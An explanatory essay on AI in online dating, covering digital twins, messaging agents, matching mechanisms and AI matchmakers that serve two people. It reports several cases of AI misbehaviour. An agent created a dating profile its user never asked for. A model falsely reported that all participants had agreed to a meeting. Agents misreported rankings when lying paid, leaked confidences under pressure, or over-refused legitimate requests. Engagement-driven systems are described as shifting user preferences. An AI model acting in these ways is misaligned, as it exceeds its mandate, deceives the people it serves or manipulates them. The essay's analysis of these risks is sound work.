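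Interviews and photographs also contain information about other people. If Ruth describes her former boyfriend's drinking, or gives an app access to photos of her friends, those people have had no chance to refuse.

According to Mozilla Foundation's *Everything But Your Mother's Maiden Name*, a Catholic group bought data on users of Grindr, Scruff and OkCupid that came from an advertising network, and the data led to the outing of a priest. A leaked AI interview could reveal far more than ordinary app data like this, and users can't change their voice afterward as they would a password.

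Companies can limit the user data they keep. Matchwell, a small service that builds digital twins, says in its *AI & Voice Data Consent* that it deletes voice recordings after processing them unless the user agrees to storage. It also promises not to train AI on identifiable conversations without explicit consent. But the transcript, the summary and the twin can contain the same private information as the recording, so a user who wants to leave needs the company to delete those too.

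Twins create another risk because other people's agents talk to them. Someone could run hundreds of conversations with Ruth's twin, varying the questions until it revealed something she had told the interviewer in confidence. Ye and colleagues argue that only the owner should control a twin, so that nobody else can use it to probe or manipulate the owner. A service could also build twins only from information that users are willing to show a stranger, although this might make the twins less accurate.

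Collecting more intimate data doesn't necessarily improve predictions much. In the twin study, adding ratings from just one to three past conversations gave better predictions than the questionnaires alone. A dating service could collect similar ratings by asking users about each date, as Hinge does, without interviewing them for half an hour about their private lives or searching their photographs.

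## AI agents that message and choose for users

Simulated dates between AI twins only produce predictions, so a wrong one affects nobody until the system acts on it. An AI agent that messages people or accepts dates for a user can make mistakes that affect someone else immediately. The person an agent acts for is called its principal.

### What the user hands over

Suppose Ruth has matched with Imran and can't think what to write. She could ask a chatbot for an opening line, let an agent chat with him while she sleeps, or have an agent decide which men she should meet.

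| | What the AI decides | What Ruth still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting help | Suggested wording | Whom to write to and what to send |
| An agent that chats | What to tell Imran in her name | Whether to take over, and whether to meet him |
| An agent that chooses | Whom she likes, how she ranks them, or which date she accepts | Her instructions, and whether to turn up |

If an AI drafts a message that wrongly says Ruth wants three children, she can delete the line before sending it, but if an agent chats for her, Imran may read the line before she does. An agent that chooses matches for her can also make mistakes she never discovers, because she may not hear about the men it turned down.

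The most common uses of AI in dating are drafting messages and interpreting replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Scientific American reports that in a survey by Match and the Kinsey Institute, 26% of single Americans said they used AI to help them date, more than four times the share a year earlier. Volar, a dating app where AI clones of users went on simulated first dates, closed in 2024.

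### How people react to AI-written messages

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites six experiments in which more than 4,600 participants could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a self-description, including self-descriptions in dating profiles.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and then judge its sender. They told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, some that it could be either, and the rest nothing. Participants judged the sender much more harshly when told that AI had written the message, but those told nothing had almost the same impression as those told that the sender had written it.

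A reader who doesn't know the source should combine the two impressions:

expected impression = P(human) × impression if human + P(AI) × impression if AI

Zhu and Molnar's participants judged unlabelled messages as if AI had written almost none of them, although 46% had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks. If a reader would rate the sender 6 out of 10 for a human-written message and 3 for an AI-written one, and AI writes half of all such messages, the reader should rate the sender of an unlabelled message 4.5. Participants' impressions were too positive even when they were reminded that AI might be involved. In an article in The Conversation about two experiments with more than 1,300 participants, Molnar says that frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else.

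A sender therefore risks little by using AI until the other person finds out. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* draws on Lennart Ante's interviews with 23 dating-app users who wrote with AI and 22 who suspected or knew that a match had done so. The senders often said AI helped them express their true selves, for example by getting them past anxiety or a language barrier. Some worried about meeting in person without AI to help them talk. The receivers described feeling "violated" or "stupid". Because Ante chose people who had already used or noticed AI, the interviews don't show how common these reactions are.

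Two other experiments give conflicting results on whether an AI label makes people feel less close to a match or conversation partner. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, showed 307 people a "perfect match" and the match's answers to ten personal questions, all written by ChatGPT. Participants felt about as much closeness and romantic interest when they believed the match was an AI as when they believed it was human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in online conversations. AI partners created more closeness than human ones in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled them as human.

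Neither experiment tested a person who lets AI write for them. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's research called senders who used AI "lazy" and "insincere", but a match labelled as AI involves no hidden AI use or avoided work. If people mainly object to the missing effort, they might react more harshly to Imran using a chatbot than to the chatbot itself.

An app that learns from replies could also learn that undisclosed AI messages work well and encourage more of them, because people usually reply before they discover that AI wrote the message. The disappointment comes later, perhaps on a first date that the app has no data about.

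### The dating profile Jack Luo didn't ask for

In early 2026 Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and buy things online. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. It then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. Luo confirmed this to the news agency AFP, whose report The Star published as *Hot bots* (2026). He said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

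The agent arguably followed its instructions, since a dating site is a platform. But permission to join platforms is not a decision to start dating, and the agent could have asked Luo before publishing anything. The site could also have kept the profile hidden until he approved it.

AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, attributes this profile to the agent software. However, Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University told AFP that a person had probably connected an agent to a fake account on X, because agents on the site can only swipe, match, message and tip. If so, a person began the impersonation and an agent made it easier to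 continue.

### Willing to send, unwilling to receive

An agent that chats for a user needs other people who are willing to talk to it. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) measured this willingness by surveying 2,617 active users of the dating platform Fledge.Love in November and December 2025. Respondents saw mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches, then answered seven questions, some about having such an agent and others about encountering someone else's.

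Two questions matter most. One asked how respondents would feel if their agent talked with a potential partner while they were away, and the other how they would feel if someone's agent responded to them. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 2,499 complete sets of answers, which implies roughly these shares:

| | Using their own agent | Talking to someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|
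| Yes | 38% | 12% |
| Maybe | 24% | 28% |
| No | 38% | 60% |

Users were about three times as likely to say yes to having an agent as to talking with one. If "maybe" counts too, the shares are 62% for having an agent and 40% for talking with one, a smaller but still substantial gap.

The model scores each person's openness to agents on a scale where 0 is average and most people fall between −1 and 1. Each answer has a threshold, the level of openness at which a person has a 50% chance of giving that answer or a more positive one. The threshold for answering at least "maybe" was −0.38 for using one's own agent and 0.32 for talking to someone else's. Under the model, a person of average openness has an 83% chance of answering at least "maybe" about using their own agent, but only a 29% chance about talking to someone else's.

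The same people answered both questions, so the gap isn't a difference between two groups. About 41% of respondents were more positive about using their own agent than about talking to someone else's, and only 2% were the other way round. In one group identified in the study, about a quarter of users, 98% wanted or might want to try their own agent, but only 10% would definitely talk to one that contacted them.

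A separate survey of 2,894 users in spring 2026 asked about AI features that don't speak for users. About 80% were interested in a description of how they and a match might get on, and 79% in a summary of their personality test. Fewer, 62%, were interested in tips on what to write to a match. Users seem to become more reluctant as AI gets more involved in their conversations, although different people answered the two surveys.

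### Simulating a market full of agents

Leshchikova and colleagues then simulated what would happen if agents contacted users at random. They counted Ruth's agent contacting Imran and Imran's agent contacting Ruth as separate cases. A contact works only if the sender uses an agent and the receiver is willing to talk to it. If only firm answers count, the chance of both is 0.38 × 0.116, or 4.4%. If each "maybe" counts as half a yes, the chance rises to 12.8%.

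These figures are low partly because many users wouldn't send an agent at all. For recipients, it matters more that only 12% to 26% of agents' contacts would reach someone willing to receive them. This share was lower for men's agents contacting women (8% to 21%) than for women's agents contacting men (13% to 28%).

The researchers simulated two remedies. A reciprocity rule lets people use an agent only if they are fairly willing to talk to other people's. Routing sends agents only to the users who are most open to them. Counting only firm answers, their results imply these approximate numbers for every 1,000 directed pairs:

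| | Contacts by agents | Welcome | Not welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 380 | 44 | 336 |
| Reciprocity rule | 170 | 20 | 150 |
| Routing to the most open 25% | 95 | 37 | 58 |
| Routing to the most open 10% | 38 | 25 | 13 |

The reciprocity rule excludes about two-thirds of likely senders but doesn't direct the remaining agents towards willing receivers, so it cuts welcome and unwelcome contacts by the same proportion. Routing contacts to the most open quarter of receivers removes more than four-fifths of unwelcome contacts and only about a sixth of welcome ones.

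Routing might work less well on a real app. The simulation drops every contact with a less open user, but real agents could send those messages to the open users instead. Those users would then each get four times as many messages and might stop being open. Open users also tended to be frustrated that their matches led nowhere, and the researchers warn companies against targeting them to promote the feature. A setting that lets users refuse messages from agents would respect their wishes without predicting them, as long as the app can identify the agents.

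The study measured what people said about mock-ups, not how they behaved. All respondents volunteered on one platform, and only 232 of those asked about agents used the English form rather than the Russian one. The two key questions differed in wording as well as role, so wording could account for some of the gap. Pairing people at random does not reflect the agent's proposed use, which is to write to matches, who have already liked each other and may be more forgiving.

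Two of the four researchers on *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) work for Fleamily, the company behind the platform. This is a reason for some caution, although a company hoping to sell agents would probably not welcome the main finding. The team released the anonymised answers with the paper, so others can check the analysis.

### What happens when messages cost nothing

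Agents can also change how many messages people send. In the example based on the formula from Hitsch and colleagues, a man with a 5% chance of success wrote only if he valued the match at 14.6 or more. If an agent removes the effort of writing and the pain of rejection, that threshold drops to 5, and it makes sense for him to contact anyone he would rather match with than keep searching.

Agents that send messages for users can start an arms race. Suppose an app has 40 men and 40 women, and each woman has time to read ten messages a day. At first each man writes to the ten women he likes best. If their choices are evenly spread, each woman gets ten messages and reads them all. Then every man gets an agent that writes to all 40 women. Each woman now gets 40 messages and still reads ten.

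Each man still reaches ten women on average, but they are a random ten instead of the ten he likes best. A man who goes back to writing ten messages himself will reach only two or three women, so no man wants to be the first to stop using an agent. The women are worse off too, because a message no longer shows that its sender chose them.

Recipients could use agents to screen messages, and senders could respond with agents that are better at getting past the screen. Constructor University also warns of an arms race between AI-written messages and people's attempts to detect them. Detection is a poor defence if people can't recognise AI text, and it may lead them to reject sincere people who write like a chatbot.

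It isn't clear how common AI-written messages are on dating apps. Scientific American cites a survey in which six in ten dating-app users believed they had come across an AI-written conversation, but this is better evidence of how many users suspect AI than of how much it is used.

Ante favours optional, verifiable disclosure over a ban on AI use, which would be hard to enforce and could hurt people who need help with a language. But if disclosure is optional, senders who hide their use of AI will have an advantage over those who disclose it. Limiting how many people a user can contact, for example by giving each user two virtual roses to send, directly limits the number of messages, because an agent would also have to choose whom to contact.

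### Agents in a matching mechanism

A platform could collect a ranking from each agent and calculate the pairs centrally, instead of having agents message everyone. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared this with free negotiation in small markets of five proposers and five receivers, with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents. The markets involved jobs, high schools or nursery places, not dating. Each agent received a ranking to pursue and full information about everyone else's, and each combination of conditions ran 100 times.

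In free negotiation, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could make, accept or reject offers. In one version, the system paired agents at random each round, and in the other, proposers chose whom to approach. The centralized mechanisms included deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, in which proposers take turns, in random order, picking partners.

The researchers counted a result as efficient if no proposer could get a better partner without another proposer getting a worse one. The ranges below cover different rankings, models and types of market:

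| | Stable results | Efficient results |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, random pairing | 60% at most | 46% at most |
| Negotiation, proposers choose | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | Depends on the rankings |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the rankings | At least 99% |

Negotiation sometimes worked very well, with agents reaching a stable result in 99% or 100% of runs under three sets of conditions in which proposers could choose whom to approach. But deferred acceptance was much more dependable. Random serial dictatorship scored highest on efficiency only because the measure ignores receivers, whose wishes matter just as much in dating.

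The agents also reported their rankings truthfully more often than people had in earlier experiments:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The efficiency-adjusted version gives proposers better partners but sacrifices some stability, and proposers can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. For the first two rows, the researchers reused the instructions from the human experiment and compared results for similar sets of rankings. The instructions for random serial dictatorship differed, which makes that comparison less exact.

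The agents were truthful mainly when the rules rewarded it. Under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately, a proposer rejected by a popular partner may find their next choice already taken. The agents often misreported their rankings under this mechanism, and many got better partners by doing so. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, misreporting often backfired. Wording also affected truthfulness, with GPT-5.2 agents less truthful in the job market than in the mathematically identical school markets.

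The experiment also had only proposers submit rankings, although under deferred acceptance only receivers can gain by lying, as X did by turning down A. In a dating service, receivers would have agents too. Agents that found profitable lies under the Boston mechanism might also find lies like X's, at least in a small market where they know everyone's preferences.

### A truthful report of the wrong ranking

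Hoshino and colleagues counted a report as truthful if it matched the ranking they had given the agent. A dating agent has to work out its user's ranking before it can report it.

Suppose Ruth's agent interviews her and ranks Callum first, Mateusz second and Imran third. If she had dated all three, she would have ranked Imran first and Callum second. The agent submits its ranking unchanged, Ruth's side proposes, and Callum accepts. A measure that compares the submitted ranking with the agent's own counts this report as truthful, but Ruth has missed the man she would have preferred. If the agent had submitted a ranking with Imran first, the same measure would have counted it as a misreport, although it would have served her better.

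By a rough calculation, an agent whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how satisfied Ruth would be will correctly identify the best of 20 men about 13% of the time. If that agent reported truthfully 95% of the time instead of 55%, the chance that the best man tops her submitted list would rise from about 7% to 12%, ignoring misreports that happen to put him first. An agent that always identified the best man but reported truthfully only 55% of the time would put him first at least 55% of the time.

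Before submitting its ranking, an agent could show it to Ruth and ask her to correct it. She would catch some mistakes, such as ranking a man who doesn't want children too high. She still wouldn't learn that she would prefer Imran, because she hasn't met him either.

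## When one AI serves both people

A matchmaker like Known's interviews both Ruth and Imran, proposes the date to both and charges both, so it can't leave Imran to look after himself, as an agent acting only for Ruth could. It has two principals, whose interests may differ, and an owner that wants revenue.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. In an ordinary assistance game, a machine helps one person whose preferences it has to learn, so the person gains by revealing them accurately. In a multi-principal game, the machine tries to maximise some combination of several people's benefits, but each person cares about their own and so has a reason to mislead the machine.

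Language models have mostly learned from conversations with one user at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on requests from several simulated colleagues. Nearly all followed instructions less accurately when the colleagues disagreed, and GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The models had a rule that senior staff outrank junior staff in a dispute. Neither Ruth nor Imran outranks the other, so a designer has to choose a different rule.

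### Choosing between two introductions

Suppose the matchmaker can introduce Ruth to either Mateusz or Imran. It estimates how much each person would benefit from an introduction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who declines can expect a benefit of 0.3 from spending the evening with friends or meeting someone else.

| | Ruth's benefit | The man's benefit | Sum | Product | Minimum | Worse off than by declining |
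|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Mateusz | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 | Mateusz |
| Ruth and Imran | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Nobody |

The sum favours Mateusz, while the product, the minimum and a rule that nobody may end up worse off all favour Imran. This doesn't change if we also count the man who stays at home, who gets 0.3 either way.

When we add the figures, we assume that a tenth of a point is worth as much to Ruth as to the men. But she may simply describe her feelings more strongly than they do. If we halve her figures to allow for this, the sum favours Imran, 0.75 to 0.65.

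To use the minimum, we have to be able to tell who is worse off. If we divide Ruth's figures by five, she becomes the worse-off person in both pairs, and her pairing with Mateusz has the higher minimum, 0.18 to 0.10.

Such changes don't affect which pair has the higher product, the measure behind Nash social welfare, because dividing Ruth's figures by five divides both products by five. However, the ranking does depend on where the scale starts. If we add one point to each man's figure, Ruth and Mateusz win by 1.08 to 0.75. A designer can avoid this by multiplying how much each person would gain compared with declining. That gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for Ruth and Imran, and rules out Ruth and Mateusz because he would lose 0.1.

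The rule that nobody may end up worse off compares each person's outcome only with their own alternative, so it needs no common scale. But it doesn't rank introductions that pass, and it gives the least protection to people with the worst alternatives. If Mateusz were lonely and expected only 0.1 from declining, an introduction worth 0.2 to him would pass.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) cites experiments in which people often prefer equal outcomes. But strict equality can leave both people worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the equal division gives two people 35 each, while another gives them 45 and 65. Hosseini and Khanna also found that four language models from 2024 rarely produced equal divisions when asked for a fair one, yet two of them consistently picked equal divisions from a menu. Those models are now old, but the inconsistency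 is a good reason for a designer to specify the rule instead of asking a model to be fair.

A model given no explicit rule still has tendencies from its training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard way of learning from human comparisons works much like a Borda count. This voting rule favours answers most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and nobody chose it with couples in mind.

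### Why people might exaggerate

A matchmaker that adds up reported benefits rewards people for exaggerating. Mateusz can avoid the introduction by reporting 0 instead of 0.2, which lowers the sum to 0.9 and puts Imran ahead. If Ruth expects this, she can report only 0.1 for Imran, and Mateusz is ahead again, by 0.9 to 0.6.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose openly how to combine conflicting feedback, because some rules encourage honesty more than others. If three people rate something 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, and the first person can pull it down to 4 by answering 0. The median stays at 6 however low that person's rating is. Using the median doesn't help with a couple, because the median of two ratings is their average.

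Fickinger and colleagues draw on Allan Gibbard's proof that, roughly, a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. A proposed date has only two outcomes, since it either happens or doesn't. If it happens only when both people say yes, neither can gain by lying. Your answer matters only if the other person says yes, and then answering honestly gets you the outcome you prefer. Asking both people therefore resists manipulation better than a calculation based on how much they say they would benefit, although the matchmaker still has to choose which dates to propose.

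The matchmaker can learn what users want from actions that have consequences for the users themselves. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' examples, three people vote on three options. A third of the possible preferences gave a voter a reason to lie, but only a ninth did when voters cared as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the group's result. Going on a second date is such a choice, because few people would give up an evening to mislead an algorithm. Payment is less reliable evidence, since $15 means less to a rich user than to a poor one.

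### What estate agents owe the buyer and the seller

Estate agents face a similar conflict when one firm represents both the buyer and the seller of a house, an arrangement lawyers call dual agency. California allows this if both clients consent after full disclosure. The firm then owes each client a fiduciary duty of utmost care, honesty and loyalty.

Hiroshi Horiike bought a house in Malibu through Coldwell Banker, which also represented the seller, with a different salesperson for each. The seller's salesperson gave Horiike a flyer advertising about 15,000 square feet of living area, but the building permit listed a house of 9,224 square feet and a guest house of 746, plus a garage and a basement. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Company* (2016), the Supreme Court of California ruled that this salesperson, like the firm, owed Horiike a duty to find out and disclose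 anything that materially affected the home's value or desirability.

By the same reasoning, a dating company would still face the conflict if it gave Ruth and Imran separate AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises this problem for two customers who negotiate through agents from one company. It notes that the law of agency deals with conflicts between principals through consent from all of them or, for trustees, a requirement to be impartial.

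A dual agent must also keep some secrets. Under section 2079.21 of the California Civil Code, the agent needs a client's express permission to pass on confidential facts about their finances, motivations or bargaining position that may affect the price. The agent has to tell the buyer what is wrong with the house, but can't say how badly the seller needs the money without the seller's permission. This distinction is harder to apply to dating, because the facts about Imran that Ruth would need, like a buyer asking about a house's condition, are also facts about his private life.

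### A secret the other person would want to know

Suppose Imran tells the AI in confidence that he is probably infertile, and Ruth hopes for children. The matchmaker works for her too, and if it says nothing, she could spend years with someone she would not have chosen. Ruth could fairly say that she would never accept such silence from a human adviser.

But Imran disclosed a medical fact because the AI promised to keep it private. If the AI repeats such things, users will stop confiding in it, and it will have less information it can use to protect anyone. Ruth might also be happy to adopt, and she and Imran could discuss that once they know each other.

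A reasonable compromise is for the matchmaker to ask Imran to tell her himself before they become serious. If he refuses, it can stop introducing him to people who want biological children. It should never give reasons for not introducing two people, because if it usually gave them, withholding them in his case would reveal the secret. Before the interview, the service could also list the facts it won't hide from a match, such as that a user is married.

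Language models can't yet reliably keep such promises on their own. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, models had to protect confidential records from people who tried to persuade them to reveal the contents. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information.

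*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that represent one person while talking to another. Instructions and extra training that reduced leaks also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests. (Li works for Pine AI, whose agents handle phone disputes for customers.) Some models can do well on both, since GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness in Yang and colleagues' test, although Li and Shi regard the trade-off as a structural limit. A safer design is to give the model that talks to Ruth no access to Imran's confidences.

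One component could still use both people's information to choose introductions. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading experiment in which a mediator sought the largest total gain that both sides would accept. With full information, it got close to the best possible result. When the two agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better if they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, not its exact values.

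### Flattery and warnings

An AI that describes Imran to Ruth could mention his humour and leave out his untidiness. One argument for this is that everyone puts their best side forward, and shy people may need an advocate. A frank list of faults could also prevent a date that both would have enjoyed. OkCupid's false scores suggest that a favourable introduction alone can get people talking.

However, Ruth will read a matchmaker's description as advice, while she knows Imran's own profile is an advertisement. If the AI exaggerates, it misleads her as the flyer misled Horiike, and she will be disappointed when she meets Imran. The matchmaker can choose which true things to mention first, as long as it doesn't invent anything or leave out something that would change most people's decision. Each user should also approve their own description, and the app should show which facts it has checked.

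Warnings are harder because giving one or withholding one can do serious harm. Suppose a woman reports that Callum followed her home. His next match has no other way of knowing this and could be severely harmed. But he may be innocent, since an angry former date can lie, and a warning may reveal to him who reported him, which could endanger her.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of men on the app are dangerous, and a woman who dates a man reports him 30% of the time if he is dangerous and 1% of the time if he isn't. A man with one report then has a 38% chance of being dangerous, which is 19 times the average, but he is still more likely to be harmless. If a second woman independently reports him, the chance rises to 95%.

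The app should therefore stop introducing Callum after the first report while a person investigates, instead of passing the accusation on to his matches. If he is innocent, a few weeks without dates would harm him, but much less than a false warning to every woman he matches with. If he already has a date arranged, the app can postpone it without saying why. After a second independent report, or if someone is in immediate danger, the case for telling people directly is much stronger.

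### Persuading people to accept or to change

Ruth would gain 0.9 from meeting Mateusz, who wants to decline. Their combined total is 0.6 if both stay at home and 1.1 if the AI talks him into going, so maximising the sum favours pressuring him. The best argument for some persuasion is that people judge profiles poorly, as Erica Solberg's first match from Known suggests.

But the AI is a poor judge of who will get along, and a company that charges for each date makes money whenever someone accepts. Mateusz's ability to refuse is his main protection if the AI's estimate is wrong. If the AI can get people to accept by persisting, agreeable people will go on the most unwanted dates. The AI could give him one honest reason to reconsider, then accept his answer. It shouldn't tell him that Ruth will be hurt, and declining should take no more taps than accepting.

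An AI matchmaker could also try to change what people want. Suppose Ruth wants a churchgoer and few live nearby. The AI can search farther away, or it can spend weeks telling her that faith hardly matters in a marriage. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research showing that systems designed to maximise engagement have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A satisfaction survey wouldn't detect this, because Ruth would answer it based on her new preferences.

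Influencing a user's preferences can sometimes be justified. Ruth's ideals may be mistaken, and a good friend might question them too. Some preferences also harm other people, as when users reject a whole ethnic group, and an AI that never questions these preferences helps to maintain them. But a company whose AI talks privately to millions of people could change what a whole society looks for in a partner. When the AI serves both people in a match, the company would also have an incentive to change the preferences of whichever person gives in more easily.

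Conitzer and colleagues ask whether "correcting" people's preferences could remove valuable information or become an excuse for discarding inconvenient feedback. As a practical limit, the company could let the AI offer relevant facts, such as how many more men Ruth would see without the requirement, but not train it on whether she changes her mind. The company could also leave a random group of users alone and compare how satisfied both groups are a year later. No experiment can settle whether Ruth's old or new preferences should count, so the company would still have to decide that.

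### Rules for a matchmaker with two principals

Both people should consent at each step that exposes them to something new, such as sharing a description, opening a chat or meeting. IBJ already works roughly like this. On Fledge.Love, far fewer people were willing to talk to someone else's agent than to use their own, so the AI can't treat one person's consent as consent from both. Estate agents in California must disclose whom they represent "as soon as practicable", and their clients must confirm it in writing by the time they sign the contract.

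No trial has tested whether asking for consent repeatedly leads to better relationships, and it reduces the number of matches. If each person says yes 90% of the time at each of four steps, only 43% of pairs get through. A matchmaker should therefore ask for consent only when the answer matters. It should also store the answers outside the language model, which can misreport them. In Yang and colleagues' meeting-scheduling test, Llama 3 70B produced a message saying everyone had agreed, although one participant had said the time didn't work. The best model, GLM-5.3, arranged a suitable meeting only 80.1% of the time.

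Each person also needs a floor, a minimum acceptable outcome, so that a large benefit to one can't justify harm to the other. The arithmetic above supports this, as does the success of Erdogan and colleagues' mediator, which needed both sides to accept. But their agents knew exactly what each good was worth to them, while a matchmaker's estimates of compatibility are weak. If it refuses every pair with an estimate below 0.3, estimation errors will make it block many good dates. It should apply the floor strictly to safety and firm requirements, and otherwise rely on the two people's own answers. It can also check how groups of users fare by comparing people who received introductions with similar people randomly assigned to wait.

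The matchmaker should disclose who pays for an introduction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a shopping agent that buys from a more expensive seller with which its company has a deal. The agent has been disloyal even though the customer pays less than their maximum. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the same principle to secret instructions from the company that runs an agent. On a dating app, Ruth might have a pleasant evening with Imran without learning that the app ranked him first because he had bought a boost. Lange argues that a developer can fail in its duty to a user without causing any harm, though he leaves conflicts between users to later work.

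Disclosing conflicts of interest may not be enough. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) expect companies to bury such disclosures in their terms of use, or to show so many that people dismiss them, as they do with privacy notices. They recommend designing clear conflicts out of the system and prominently disclosing any that remain. For a matchmaker, this means that payment shouldn't affect whom it recommends as compatible, and that any paid placement should be labeled on the profile itself. The legal principle is well established, but how such labels affect daters is unknown.

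Finally, the matchmaker should ask each person privately for feedback after they meet. It should store the two answers separately instead of averaging them, because an average of 0.55 could mean 0.9 for Ruth and 0.2 for Mateusz. This rule has the most direct evidence, since past ratings improved predictions in the study of AI twins. But those ratings came from friendly video calls, and people who had a frightening date may not reply.

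### Hiring and negotiation

Like a matchmaking AI, an AI that recommends candidates to employers needs both sides to agree. But a candidate's alternative may be unemployment, and a floor set by that alternative would allow almost any job. The system therefore needs an outside standard, such as legal minimums for pay and safety. A dater can refuse someone without giving a reason, but an employer may not reject people because of their ethnicity, so an auditor must be able to examine employers' refusals.

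A bad job is also harder to leave than a bad first date. Ruth can go home, but someone who has quit a job and moved to another city can't easily go back. So the system should disclose more before the candidate accepts, including the pay and what former employees said about the manager. Feedback after a few months would be useful, though employees will be honest only if their manager can't identify their answers.

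In a negotiation, the two sides can use money to correct an uneven result. If the benefits of 0.9 and 0.2 came from a business deal, the first party could pay the second 0.3, leaving them with 0.6 and 0.5. Maximising the sum is then much easier to defend, as long as the first party pays.

Mutual consent does less to ensure fairness in bargaining. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for something worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between makes both better off, but a price of $98 gives the seller $38 of the $40 gain and the buyer only $2. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements from 0 to 1, where 1 means an equal split, and $98 would score 0.19. When Grok 4.7 agents learned each other's exact limits, they agreed in every negotiation instead of 80%, but the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A mediator that serves both sides therefore needs a rule for dividing the gain as well as a floor,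 and it should keep each side's limit secret.

In December 2025, according to Erdogan and colleagues, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain for about seventy people, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Models from one company represented both buyers and sellers, much as Coldwell Banker did in a Malibu home sale. California courts have let clients cancel a sale when an estate agent hid such an arrangement, even without proof of harm. A dating service can refund its fee but can't undo a relationship, so it has more reason to settle conflicts before two people meet.
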